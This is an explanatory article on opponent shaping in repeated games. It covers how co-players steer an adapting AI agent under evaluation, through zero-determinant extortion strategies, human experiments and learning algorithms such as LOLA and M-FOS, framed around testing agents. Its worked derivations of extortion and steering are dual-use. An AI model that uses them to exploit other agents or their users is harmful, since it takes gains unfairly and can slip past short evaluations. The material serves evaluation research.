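# Co-players that reshape an evaluated agent's behaviour over repeated interaction

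## Repeated games, adapting agents and co-players that steer them

An AI agent that deals repeatedly with the same partner may change its behaviour because it learns from their interactions, keeps notes on them, or reads the record of them before its next move. The partner can take this into account when choosing its own actions. In multi-agent learning, *shaping* means steering another agent's behaviour by influencing how it adapts. *Opponent shaping* refers to the family of learning algorithms that do this, whether or not the two agents are rivals.

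Shaping matters when people test AI agents before letting them negotiate, trade or share resources. In such a test, an *evaluated agent*, whose dispositions the tester wants to know, interacts with one or more *co-players* (or partners), which may be friendly or hostile. If the agent's behaviour depends on whom it has dealt with and for how long, a test of a few exchanges measures only its initial behaviour. Most of the research uses small games with two players and two moves, because in these games researchers can state exactly what each player gains or loses.

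### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, give the conventional payoffs: two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

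Any four payoffs in that order give the same dilemma. Repeated play also requires that twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the highest and lowest payoffs. The conventional numbers meet this condition (6 against 5), so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to earlier moves. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and it won. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates scores 60 points in 20 rounds. A player who always defects scores 24, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19. The advantage of cooperating comes entirely from later rounds,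 so there is none in a one-round game. In theory, there is also none when both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because nothing follows it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore tend to work with games that have no known end.

Each move in tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes any strategy of this kind with five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For tit-for-tat, the probability is 1 in the first round and after any round in which the other player cooperated, and 0 otherwise. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, which are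 pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone. Examples include both players always defecting and both playing tit-for-tat. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium two adapting players reach, which leaves room for one player to influence the outcome.

### Rounds, episodes and lifetimes

A *round* is one joint move. An *episode* is a run of rounds after which learners may update. A *lifetime* is all the episodes over which learning or memory continues without a reset. The *horizon* is the number of rounds or episodes over which an evaluation or a steering partner counts results.

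Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had two language-model agents play five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each. One agent was a *naive learner*, which improves its own payoff while treating its partner as a fixed part of the environment. It updated after every episode, so its horizon was 20 rounds. The steering agent kept a running record through all five episodes and updated only at the end, so its horizon was 100 rounds and included five of its partner's updates.

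Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) also used 100 rounds in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, but as a single episode in which no agent's weights changed. The number of rounds in an experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much opportunity there was for steering, which also depends on what could change during the experiment and when.

### Other games, and the trouble with comparing scores

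Three more games recur in this research, and the payoffs below are those that Garcia Segura and colleagues use.

- In Chicken, two players who both swerve get 2 each and one who goes straight against a swerver gets 3 to the swerver's 1, but both lose 5 if neither swerves.
- In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each and two who both hunt hare get 1 each, while a lone stag hunter gets 0 and the partner who chose hare gets 3.
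- In Matching Pennies, one player wins a point from the other when their coins match and loses a point when they differ, so neither can gain except at the other's expense.

Even the prisoner's dilemma comes with different numbers in different papers.

| Payoffs used by | Defects on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and Dyson | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
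| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weis and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Foerster and colleagues | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

An average payoff of 1 per round means mutual defection on the scales in the first two rows but mutual cooperation on Weis and colleagues' scale. An average of −1 means full cooperation on Foerster and colleagues' scale, but on Weis and colleagues' scale it is what a player gets when its partner exploits it in every round. An average of 3.9 is close to the maximum of 4 on one scale but well below the maximum of 5 on another.

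Converting payoffs to a common scale makes only some scores comparable. Adding 2 to every payoff of Foerster and colleagues gives those of Weis and colleagues, so the two games are the same. However, adding a constant or multiplying by one cannot turn payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 into 4, 3, 1, 0. The gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is 2 points in both, but the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator is 2 points in the first and 1 point in the second. A score therefore means little without its scale, and scores on different scales may not be comparable at all.

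### How an evaluated agent can change

A partner can influence an agent's later behaviour only through something in the agent that past interaction alters. There are three such channels.

**Weight updates between episodes.** After an episode, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the numerical parameters of the agent's network, so that moves that led to high payoffs become more likely. Foerster and colleagues write the naive learner's update as a single step. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be player 1's expected total payoff when the two players have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The learner moves θ₁ a small distance in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, with θ₂ held fixed. That direction depends on θ₂, which the partner controls, so a partner that changes how it plays also changes what the learner learns. This kind of updating also occurs outside games. Foerster and colleagues give the example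 of a company that periodically trains and sends out new driving policies using data from a fleet of autonomous cars.

**Memory carried across sessions.** Even if its weights stay fixed, an agent can start a new episode with stored information about earlier ones, such as notes, a summary or a log. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their steering agent a tally, in its prompt, of how often each of the four outcomes had occurred so far. An evaluated agent with a similar record could be influenced through it, because its partner chooses one of the two moves that make up each outcome, and the effect could appear in a later session.

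**In-context adaptation.** An agent with fixed weights and no stored memory can still change its behaviour in response to the history of the current interaction. Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a history step by step, against partners with randomly drawn one-round strategies. The networks were not told which partner they faced, but learned to infer it from the moves and settle on a best reply within the episode. The experimenters then froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, that is, to make cooperation the frozen network's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. The frozen network could be steered because it still adapted within each episode. These networks were far simpler than language models, but Weis and colleagues expect the result to carry over because language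 models also adapt in context.

A co-player cannot steer an agent that has none of these channels and ignores history. Such an agent can still do badly. One that cooperates unconditionally scores 0 per round against a constant defector on the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale, but it behaves the same way in round 1,000 as in round 1. Its losses are evidence of exploitation rather than steering. Tit-for-tat is only just steerable. It responds to its partner's last move, so the partner can trigger defection or cooperation, but each move affects only the next reply.

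### Three kinds of bad partner

An invented example shows why it matters how the partner chooses its moves. An evaluated agent cooperates in the first round, and after that cooperates whenever its average payoff so far is above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. It plays 30 rounds on the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale against each of three partners.

One partner plays a fixed harmful strategy, defecting in every round. Another reacts to the agent's last move, defecting in the first round and then copying what the agent did in the previous one. A third chooses its moves for their effect on the agent's later behaviour. It cooperates for ten rounds, which raises the agent's average to 3, and then defects for twenty rounds, until the average falls back to 1.

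| Partner | Agent's total | Partner's total | Rounds in which the agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29 | 34 | 1 |
| Opens with a defection, then copies | 86 | 91 | 29 |
| Cooperates for ten rounds, then defects | 30 | 130 | 30 |

The agent protects itself from the constant defector after one bad round. With the copying partner, there is some early defection, then both cooperate from the fourth round on. Against the steering partner, the agent cooperates to the end and the partner scores 130 points, whereas steady mutual cooperation would have given each side 90. The agent's own total is nearly the same as against the constant defector, so a tester who recorded only that score would hardly notice a difference. A tester who stopped this match after ten rounds would have seen only mutual cooperation.

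Only the steering partner makes use of the agent's adaptation, and research on opponent shaping is about such partners. Their strategies can be simple and fixed. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, like tit-for-tat, are fixed rules that depend only on the previous round, and they remark that a player can leave one running unattended while the other player adapts to it. A reactive partner and a steering one may make the same move, or even follow the same complete rule, but the steering partner, or whoever designed it, selects its moves for how they will change the other agent's behaviour.

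### Concession, escalation and mutual benefit

Two directions of drift matter most to a tester. The first is *concession*, in which the evaluated agent gives up more over time without a matching return. Suppose it buys parts every week from a supplier's agent, and each deal creates a gain of 100 euros for the two to divide. In the first week they split it evenly. The supplier's agent then starts to refuse even splits and agrees only when the buyer accepts slightly less. By the tenth week the evaluated agent opens by asking for just 30 euros, although delivery and quality have not changed. Accepting a lower share in exchange for faster delivery would not count as concession.

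*Escalation* means that the evaluated agent becomes more hostile or retaliatory over time, often leaving both sides worse off. In the same trade, the supplier's agent walks away from one deal without giving a reason. The evaluated agent responds by rejecting the next offer, then the next two, and by the tenth week it rejects equal splits like those it accepted at the start. Each refusal costs both sides 50 euros.

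In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent concedes when it cooperates more and more often with a partner that cooperates no more than before. It escalates when it defects more often, including after rounds in which the partner cooperated. Neither pattern alone proves that the agent has reasoned badly. Press and Dyson compare a player under extortion to someone given an ultimatum, who can accept a meagre but positive share or refuse it and hurt both sides in the hope that the other will ask for less. Refusing makes sense only if the partner might give way, which a partner with a fixed rule never will. To judge the agent's conduct, a tester needs to know how the partner would have responded to resistance.

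Steering can also leave both players better off. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Stag Hunt, pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 per round, out of a possible 4 each. When a steering agent replaced one of the learners, the pair consistently settled on stag and each player averaged 3.96. The training method rewards the steering agent only for its own total payoff, which in Stag Hunt is highest when the partner also does well. In the prisoner's dilemma, where that payoff is highest when the partner cooperates and gets nothing back, the same method produced an agent that exploited its partner almost completely.

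## Fixed strategies that extort an adapting partner

Press and Dyson's extortion strategies steer an adapting agent by a fixed rule. When the agent cooperates more, it earns more, but the co-player's payoff rises by even more. A player who uses such a strategy is called an extortioner. Extortion strategies belong to a larger family that Press and Dyson called *zero-determinant strategies*, each of which lets a player unilaterally fix a relation between the two players' payoffs.

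### How a fixed rule ties two payoffs together

A zero-determinant strategy is *memory-one*: like tit-for-tat, it depends only on the outcome of the previous round, so it comes down to four probabilities of cooperating. Below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the extortioner's move first, so DC is a round in which the extortioner defected and the agent cooperated. All payoffs are on the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale, where mutual defection pays 1. A player's *surplus* is whatever it earns above that 1. An extortion strategy enforces the relation

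extortioner's average surplus = χ × agent's average surplus

where χ (chi), the *extortion factor*, is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses.

In Press and Dyson's example, which has a factor of 3, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. The table shows where these numbers come from.

| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Agent's surplus | First minus 3 × second | Divided by 26 | Chance of cooperating next |
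|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the previous column's figure plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or plus 0 if it has just defected. The previous column's figure is therefore the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating from one round to the next.

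Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that this is enough. A probability always stays between 0 and 1, so the expected changes can never add up to more than 1 or less than −1, however long the match lasts. Their average per round must shrink toward zero. But each change is the extortioner's surplus minus three times the agent's surplus, divided by 26. If that averages zero, the extortioner's average surplus is three times the agent's. The argument makes no assumption about how the agent plays. (Press and Dyson's own proof writes the average payoffs in terms of determinants, one of which the strategy sets to zero, and this gave the family its name.)

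The same sum shows how quickly the relation becomes accurate. After N rounds, the extortioner's surplus minus three times the agent's surplus has an expected average within 26/N of zero. This bound is 0.43 points after 60 rounds and 0.05 after 500, so the relation can be less exact in a short match. An extortioner can tighten the bound by dividing by a number smaller than 26, but no smaller than 13, because below that one of the probabilities would be negative.

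Press and Dyson prove that if one player remembers only the last round, any strategy the other player bases on a longer history gives the same scores as some strategy based on the last round alone. A longer memory therefore does not exempt the agent from the relation. The agent can use the full record of a match to work out what kind of partner it has, but not to earn a larger share from a partner whose rule stays fixed.

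### What the agent gains by giving in

Suppose the agent cooperates in every round with a fixed probability, whatever happened before. The averages against the factor-3 extortioner are then as follows.

| Agent's chance of cooperating | Share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Agent's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.04 |
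| 1 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.82 |

Each step toward cooperation raises the agent's payoff, and full cooperation nearly doubles it, but the extortioner's lead also grows from zero to 1.82 points per round. An agent that tracks only its own score would miss this gap. The extortioner cooperates more as the agent does, but only 64% of the time when the agent always cooperates, so the agent's change counts as concession. A constant defector earns only 1 point per round because the agent's best reply is to defect. The extortioner earns 3.73 because its partial cooperation gives the agent a reason to cooperate.

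This also limits how greedy an extortioner can be. When the agent cooperates fully, an extortioner with factor χ averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the agent averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). A factor of 5 gives 3.94 and 1.59. As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's average approaches 4.33 and the agent's falls toward 1. The agent could get 1 by always defecting, so its reason to cooperate disappears. With a factor of 1, as in tit-for-tat and some other strategies, both players average 3.

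### Which adaptation paths end in full cooperation

The table compares fixed levels of cooperation, but a learner has to get from one to another by small steps. The first step is the hardest to explain, because an agent that cooperates with a defector loses a point in that round. An agent that has always defected against the factor-3 extortioner, and cooperates once before defecting again, gets 0 instead of 1 in the round where it cooperates. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26 in the next round, and after each round in which it has cooperated with a defecting agent it cooperates again with probability 1/2. This adds an average of 7/13 rounds of cooperation, each worth 4 extra points to the agent. The agent therefore gains 28/13 points and loses 1, a net gain of about 1.15 points that an agent counting only the current round would never discover.

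Press and Dyson simulated the adaptation from start to finish for an extortion factor of 5. The adapting player was a naive learner, which made small changes that raised its own score without modelling the extortioner. It began by always defecting. They tried ten versions that differed in how easily each of the player's four probabilities could change. In all ten, the extortioner ended with its maximum score, as it did in many more runs that they do not show.

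They did not prove that this always happens. Chen and Zinger later proved it for a subset of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the proof to players who value later rounds less than earlier ones. In their model, the agent accepts any change that raises its expected payoff and stops when none is left. It ends up cooperating in every round, whatever strategy it starts with. Cooperating in the first round may lower its payoff early in the adaptation, and becomes worthwhile only after its other probabilities of cooperating have risen.

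The proof holds under two conditions on the game. First, later rounds must count for enough that fixed strategies enforcing such a relation exist. On the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale, each round must count for more than half as much as the one before it. Second, the sum of the highest and lowest payoffs must exceed twice the payoff for mutual defection. All four payoff scales in the previous section's table satisfy this second condition. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.6 instead of 1, the sum would be 5, which is less than twice 2.6, or 5.2. A constant defector would then lose by taking the first step towards cooperation, so it would keep defecting, even though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

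Extortion also requires that the extortioner keep to its rule and that the agent care only about its own payoff. The agent must be able to tell which changes in its behaviour raise that payoff, and a real agent has to estimate this from a limited number of noisy rounds.

### Equaliser strategies

*Equaliser strategies* are zero-determinant strategies that fix the other player's average payoff. One of them, from Press and Dyson's formulas, cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD, again with its own move first. It cooperates in two thirds of rounds against an agent that always cooperates and in a quarter of rounds against one that always defects, but both agents average 2, as does any other agent. By choosing different probabilities, a player can hold its partner to any average from 1 to 3.

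A player cannot fix its own payoff in this way. The equaliser in the example earns 3.67 per round from a constant cooperator but only 0.75 from a constant defector. The agent earns the same payoff whichever strategy it plays, so it can hurt the equaliser by defecting without lowering its own payoff. For the same reason, a naive learner facing an equaliser has nothing to learn from.

A co-player can steer its partner by switching between equalisers. Press and Dyson suggest that a player could make its partner's score depend on any property of the partner's last 1,000 moves, and so train the partner to show that property. The player would have to switch slowly, because the partner's behaviour shows only in averages over many rounds. The mathematics also allows the method to reward defection. If a co-player set the agent's average at 3 after long spells of defection and at 1 after long spells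 of cooperation, a naive learner would have an incentive to escalate. The co-player would score only 0.5 per round while giving a constant defector 3, so it would have no reason to do this if it wanted a high payoff, but it might if it wanted to provoke the agent.

### Experiments with people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion as the theory predicts. Sixty biology students at Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program. The experimenters did not tell the students how long the game would last or what they were playing against.

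The program used one of four zero-determinant strategies. Two were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were *generous*. They rewarded cooperation in the same way, but the program took the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, so its expected payoff was never higher than its partner's. Against all four, a participant would have earned most by cooperating in every round, and each extortionate strategy gave the same incentive to cooperate as its generous counterpart.

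The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played but less than the generous programs. Strong extortion earned €0.192 per round and mild extortion €0.208, while strong generosity earned €0.237 and mild generosity €0.235. Participants cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. With generous programs, their cooperation rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. With extortionate programs, it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not a statistically significant increase, and a third of participants did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds.

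A participant who cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner lost €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as punishment. Slow learning alone would not explain it, because participants did learn that cooperation paid against the generous programs, which were just as complicated. More than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

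McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the data from the two strong treatments. Cooperation started at about 31% in both. In the last three rounds it was 85.4% against the generous program and 33.3% against the extortioner. They then simulated two kinds of learner. One accepted only changes that raised its own payoff. The other looked for changes that raised the two players' joint payoff, but gave priority to narrowing the gap between their payoffs when it was large. Only the second learner reproduced the participants' failure to cooperate fully with the extortioner.

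In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the result depended on participants not knowing that they were facing a computer, and on playing only 60 rounds, which may have been too few. They recruited 256 students and used the same strong extortion and strong generosity strategies. Half of the students played 60 rounds and half played 500. Within each group, the experimenters told half that their opponent was a computer.

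Generosity earned more whenever participants did not know this, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. When participants did know, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but extortion earned more over 500, averaging 2.94 points per round against 2.26. Participants in that 500-round group cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 points per round, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and the average across all of them was 3.13 over the last 60 rounds.

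More time was therefore not enough to make people give in. Wang and colleagues think that people expect less fairness from a machine, and that even when fairness no longer concerned them, they needed many rounds to learn how a partly random opponent responded. McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference between extortion and generosity disappears when participants know they face a computer, but in the 60-round games participants who knew still cooperated more with the generous program. Both experiments suggest that people were protected by their reluctance to accept unequal outcomes from what might be another person. An AI agent that only maximises its own payoff would lack this protection.

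People also try to extort each other, with mixed success. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion worked only in games where it was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at it made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), players who behaved like extortioners over 49 rounds earned more than their partners but less than generous players in a comparison group, and came out ahead only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus. Their partners kept defecting in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Extortion works better from a position of power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports that extortioners in a stronger position earned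 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for players in that position who did not extort and 16.1 for the extortioners' partners.

### Extortioners in a population

If two extortioners meet and each enforces a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so both players earn only the mutual-defection payoff of 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) used this kind of weakness to argue that zero-determinant strategies cannot last in an evolving population, where successful strategies spread and increasingly meet copies of themselves.

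Their main example is an equaliser that holds every partner to 2 points. They matched it with *win-stay, lose-shift*, a strategy that repeats its last move if that move scored well and changes it otherwise. The equaliser wins each match by about 2.46 to 2. But two equalisers earn only 2 each against each other, while two players using win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 each. Win-stay, lose-shift drove the equaliser to extinction even when equalisers started as 90% of the population. In separate simulations with mutation, a population of 1,024 equalisers evolved into a different, more cooperative strategy.

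*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament of 204 strategies in which winning matches again did not mean scoring well. An extortioner with a factor of 2 won 85% of its matches but ranked 200th by score, with 1.82 points per round, because 65% of its rounds were mutual defections. Tit-for-tat won no matches and ranked 69th. The top strategies, which scored 2.94 points per round, cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones. This required more than one round of memory, because no memory-one strategy can treat different opponents so differently. Longer memory helps against a varied field, though it cannot change the terms that a single fixed extortioner enforces.

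These results concern how well extortion spreads. They offer limited reassurance to someone testing a single agent, because an extortioner that meets only that agent never has to play against its own kind. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion also survives in very small populations, of up to about ten players in their simulations, and succeeds between two separate populations when one adapts more slowly than the other. In their model of hosts and the organisms living inside them, neither could extort the other when both evolved at similar speeds. When the organisms adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

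The slower population won because it did not change its strategy when that strategy succeeded. Once a partner cooperates fully, an extortioner can earn 5 per round by always defecting, instead of 3.73 by keeping to its rule. If it switches, its partner no longer has a reason to cooperate. A fixed program facing a fast-learning agent is in the same position as the slower population.

### Partners that refuse to yield

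Extortion works when the agent adapts and the co-player does not. If the agent instead keeps its strategy fixed while the co-player adapts, the agent may be able to force fair treatment. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy *unbending* if an extortioner facing it gets the highest payoff by lowering its extortion factor to 1. They identify several broad classes of such strategies, including generous zero-determinant strategies.

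For example, the strong generosity strategy from the human experiments keeps its user's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at three times its partner's. An extortioner fixes the ratio of the two players' surpluses above 1, so together the two strategies determine both payoffs. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner gets 2.5 and the generous agent gets 1.5. If the extortioner lowers its factor to 1, both get 3. If it raises the factor, its own payoff falls toward 2.33. The agent could have had 1.91 by cooperating fully, so it gives up 0.41 to create this incentive and recovers that loss only if the extortioner adapts.

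*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) extends the idea to learners that are not extortioners to begin with. It uses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other *b*. The learner bases each move only on its partner's last move, while the partner plays a fixed unbending strategy. For one class of unbending strategies, the learner's best choice is always to return cooperation if *b* is at least 1.62 (the golden ratio) times *c*.

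A fixed partner can make fairness the most profitable choice, but a learner that improves by small steps may still fail to reach it. For example, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a partner from this class could cooperate with probability 1 after CC, 2/3 after CD, 0 after DC and 1/4 after DD, where the partner's own move is listed first. Among learners that never cooperate after a defection, one that returns cooperation less than a fifth of the time earns more by returning it even less often, and so moves away from the best outcome. Above a fifth, it earns more by returning cooperation more often.

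Unbending strategies can also do well in a population. The PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy found with a search algorithm, came fourth in Knight and colleagues' tournament. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) simulates a structured population that included extortioners, unconditional cooperators and PSO Gamblers. The long-run share of PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, which limited the damage to cooperation.

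An agent can also resist without fixing its strategy in advance. When McAvoy and colleagues paired two selfish learners in the donation game, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 and random starting strategies, only about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating. When they replaced one of the two with their learner that weighs fairness and joint payoff, most pairs did. This learner sometimes cooperates at its own expense until it finds a strategy that makes cooperation the selfish player's best reply. It gives the selfish player the same incentive to cooperate as an extortioner does, but splits the gains evenly.

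## Algorithms that learn to steer a learning partner

Press and Dyson worked out their extortion strategies by hand, for a game whose payoffs they knew. Opponent-shaping algorithms learn how to steer a partner by predicting or observing how its behaviour changes as it learns. The first was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017.

### How LOLA anticipates a partner's next step

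Where a naive learner raises its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with the partner's parameters θ₂ held fixed, a LOLA agent adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

which is its payoff after the partner has taken one learning step, Δθ₂. LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, whose step is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here V₂ is the partner's payoff, ∇₂ is the rate of change with respect to θ₂, and η is the size of the step. For a small step, a first-order (straight-line) approximation gives

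V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The added term multiplies each change in the partner's parameters by what that change is worth to the LOLA agent, and sums the results. Inserting the partner's step and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update, in which δ is the agent's own step size:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Everything before the plus sign is the naive learner's update. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the LOLA agent would gain from each change in the partner's behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's behaviour affects the direction in which the partner learns. Their product pushes the agent towards behaviour that teaches the partner to do what benefits the agent.

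An invented example based on the donation game, with one number per player, shows the effect. Cooperating takes 1 point from the player who does it and gives the other player 3. The partner cooperates with probability q. The LOLA agent returns cooperation with probability r and never cooperates after a defection, so it averages 3q − rq per round and its partner averages 3rq − q. Suppose r is 0.2 and q is 0.5. Returning cooperation lowers the agent's payoff, so the naive part of its update is −q, or −0.5, and a naive learner would reduce r. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff when r is below 1/3, so the partner is learning to cooperate less.

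The extra term is η × (3 − r) × 3, or 8.4η. If η is 0.1, the term is 0.84, which outweighs the −0.5, so the LOLA agent returns more cooperation. Once r passes 1/3, the partner starts learning to cooperate. If η is 0.05, the term is 0.42, and the LOLA agent returns less cooperation, as a naive learner would. Whether the LOLA agent steers its partner therefore depends on the size of the learning step it predicts the partner will take.

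In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection gave each −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than a pair of naive learners, but the LOLA agent gained more.

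Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that another ordinary LOLA agent averaged in its place. They found this encouraging because it suggested players would gain nothing from ever more elaborate predictions of each other. They added that an adversary with a wider search might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

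### Three weaknesses and their repairs

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) points out three weaknesses in LOLA. It looks only a step or so ahead, although a partner may go through hundreds of updates. It needs the partner's payoffs and learning rule to calculate how the partner's next step would change. It also assumes that the partner is naive, so two LOLA agents each predict the other's learning wrongly.

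Foerster and colleagues had already slightly reduced the information an agent needs. In one version of LOLA, the agent estimates its partner's policy from the partner's moves, although it still assumes the partner is a naive learner. They tested this version in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins, each of which matches one player's colour. A player scores 1 for any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. When they estimated each other's policies instead, the figure was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins indiscriminately.

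Later algorithms fixed other faults. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS, 2019) scales down the extra term where it would keep the learners from settling at a stable outcome. COLA (2022) addresses the wrong predictions that two LOLA agents make about each other. It represents both players' updates with a neural network and fits them to a consistency condition, according to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). POLA, from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022), makes an agent's update depend on how the two policies behave rather than on how their parameters encode that behaviour.

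POLA corrects LOLA's sensitivity to how a policy is parameterised. Zhao and colleagues took two neural networks that had different weights but exactly the same probabilities of cooperating. After a single LOLA update, the two behaved very differently. When policies were neural networks rather than simple tables of probabilities, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection. An agent that has to infer its partner's policy from moves faces a further problem, because many sets of parameters fit the same moves and LOLA's update varies with the set it assumes. In POLA, each player looks for the policy with the highest return after the partner's update, minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. The penalty measures the difference in behaviour, so networks that behave the same way also change in the same way.

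SOS, COLA and POLA still need the partner's payoffs and learning rule. They also need its parameters or, in one version of POLA, a model of its policy. A hostile co-player in the real world would rarely have this information.

### A game whose moves are whole episodes

Lu and colleagues' own algorithm, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), does without a model of the partner's learning. It treats steering as a game in its own right, the *meta-game*, in which one move lasts a whole episode of the ordinary game:

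- The state consists of the policies that both players used in the last episode.
- The action is the policy that the steering agent will use in the next episode.
- The reward is the steering agent's total payoff in that episode.

Between two moves of the meta-game, the partner updates its policy by whatever rule it has. The steering agent treats this update as part of the transition from one state to the next. It doesn't need to know the partner's rule to learn, by trial and error, which policies bring the partner into profitable states. In the matrix games, a lifetime lasted 100 episodes, and training rewarded the steering agent for its total payoff over all of them.

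Extortion arises because the steering agent counts this many partner updates. If only the next episode counted, it would do best by always defecting. Over 100 episodes, always defecting does poorly because the partner soon learns to defect as well. A policy that rewards cooperation earns less at first, but it teaches the partner to cooperate, and the gains in later episodes make up for the early loss. Rewarding the partner more than is needed to sustain cooperation would lower the steering agent's own total, so the best policy is an extortionate one, much like a zero-determinant extortion strategy.

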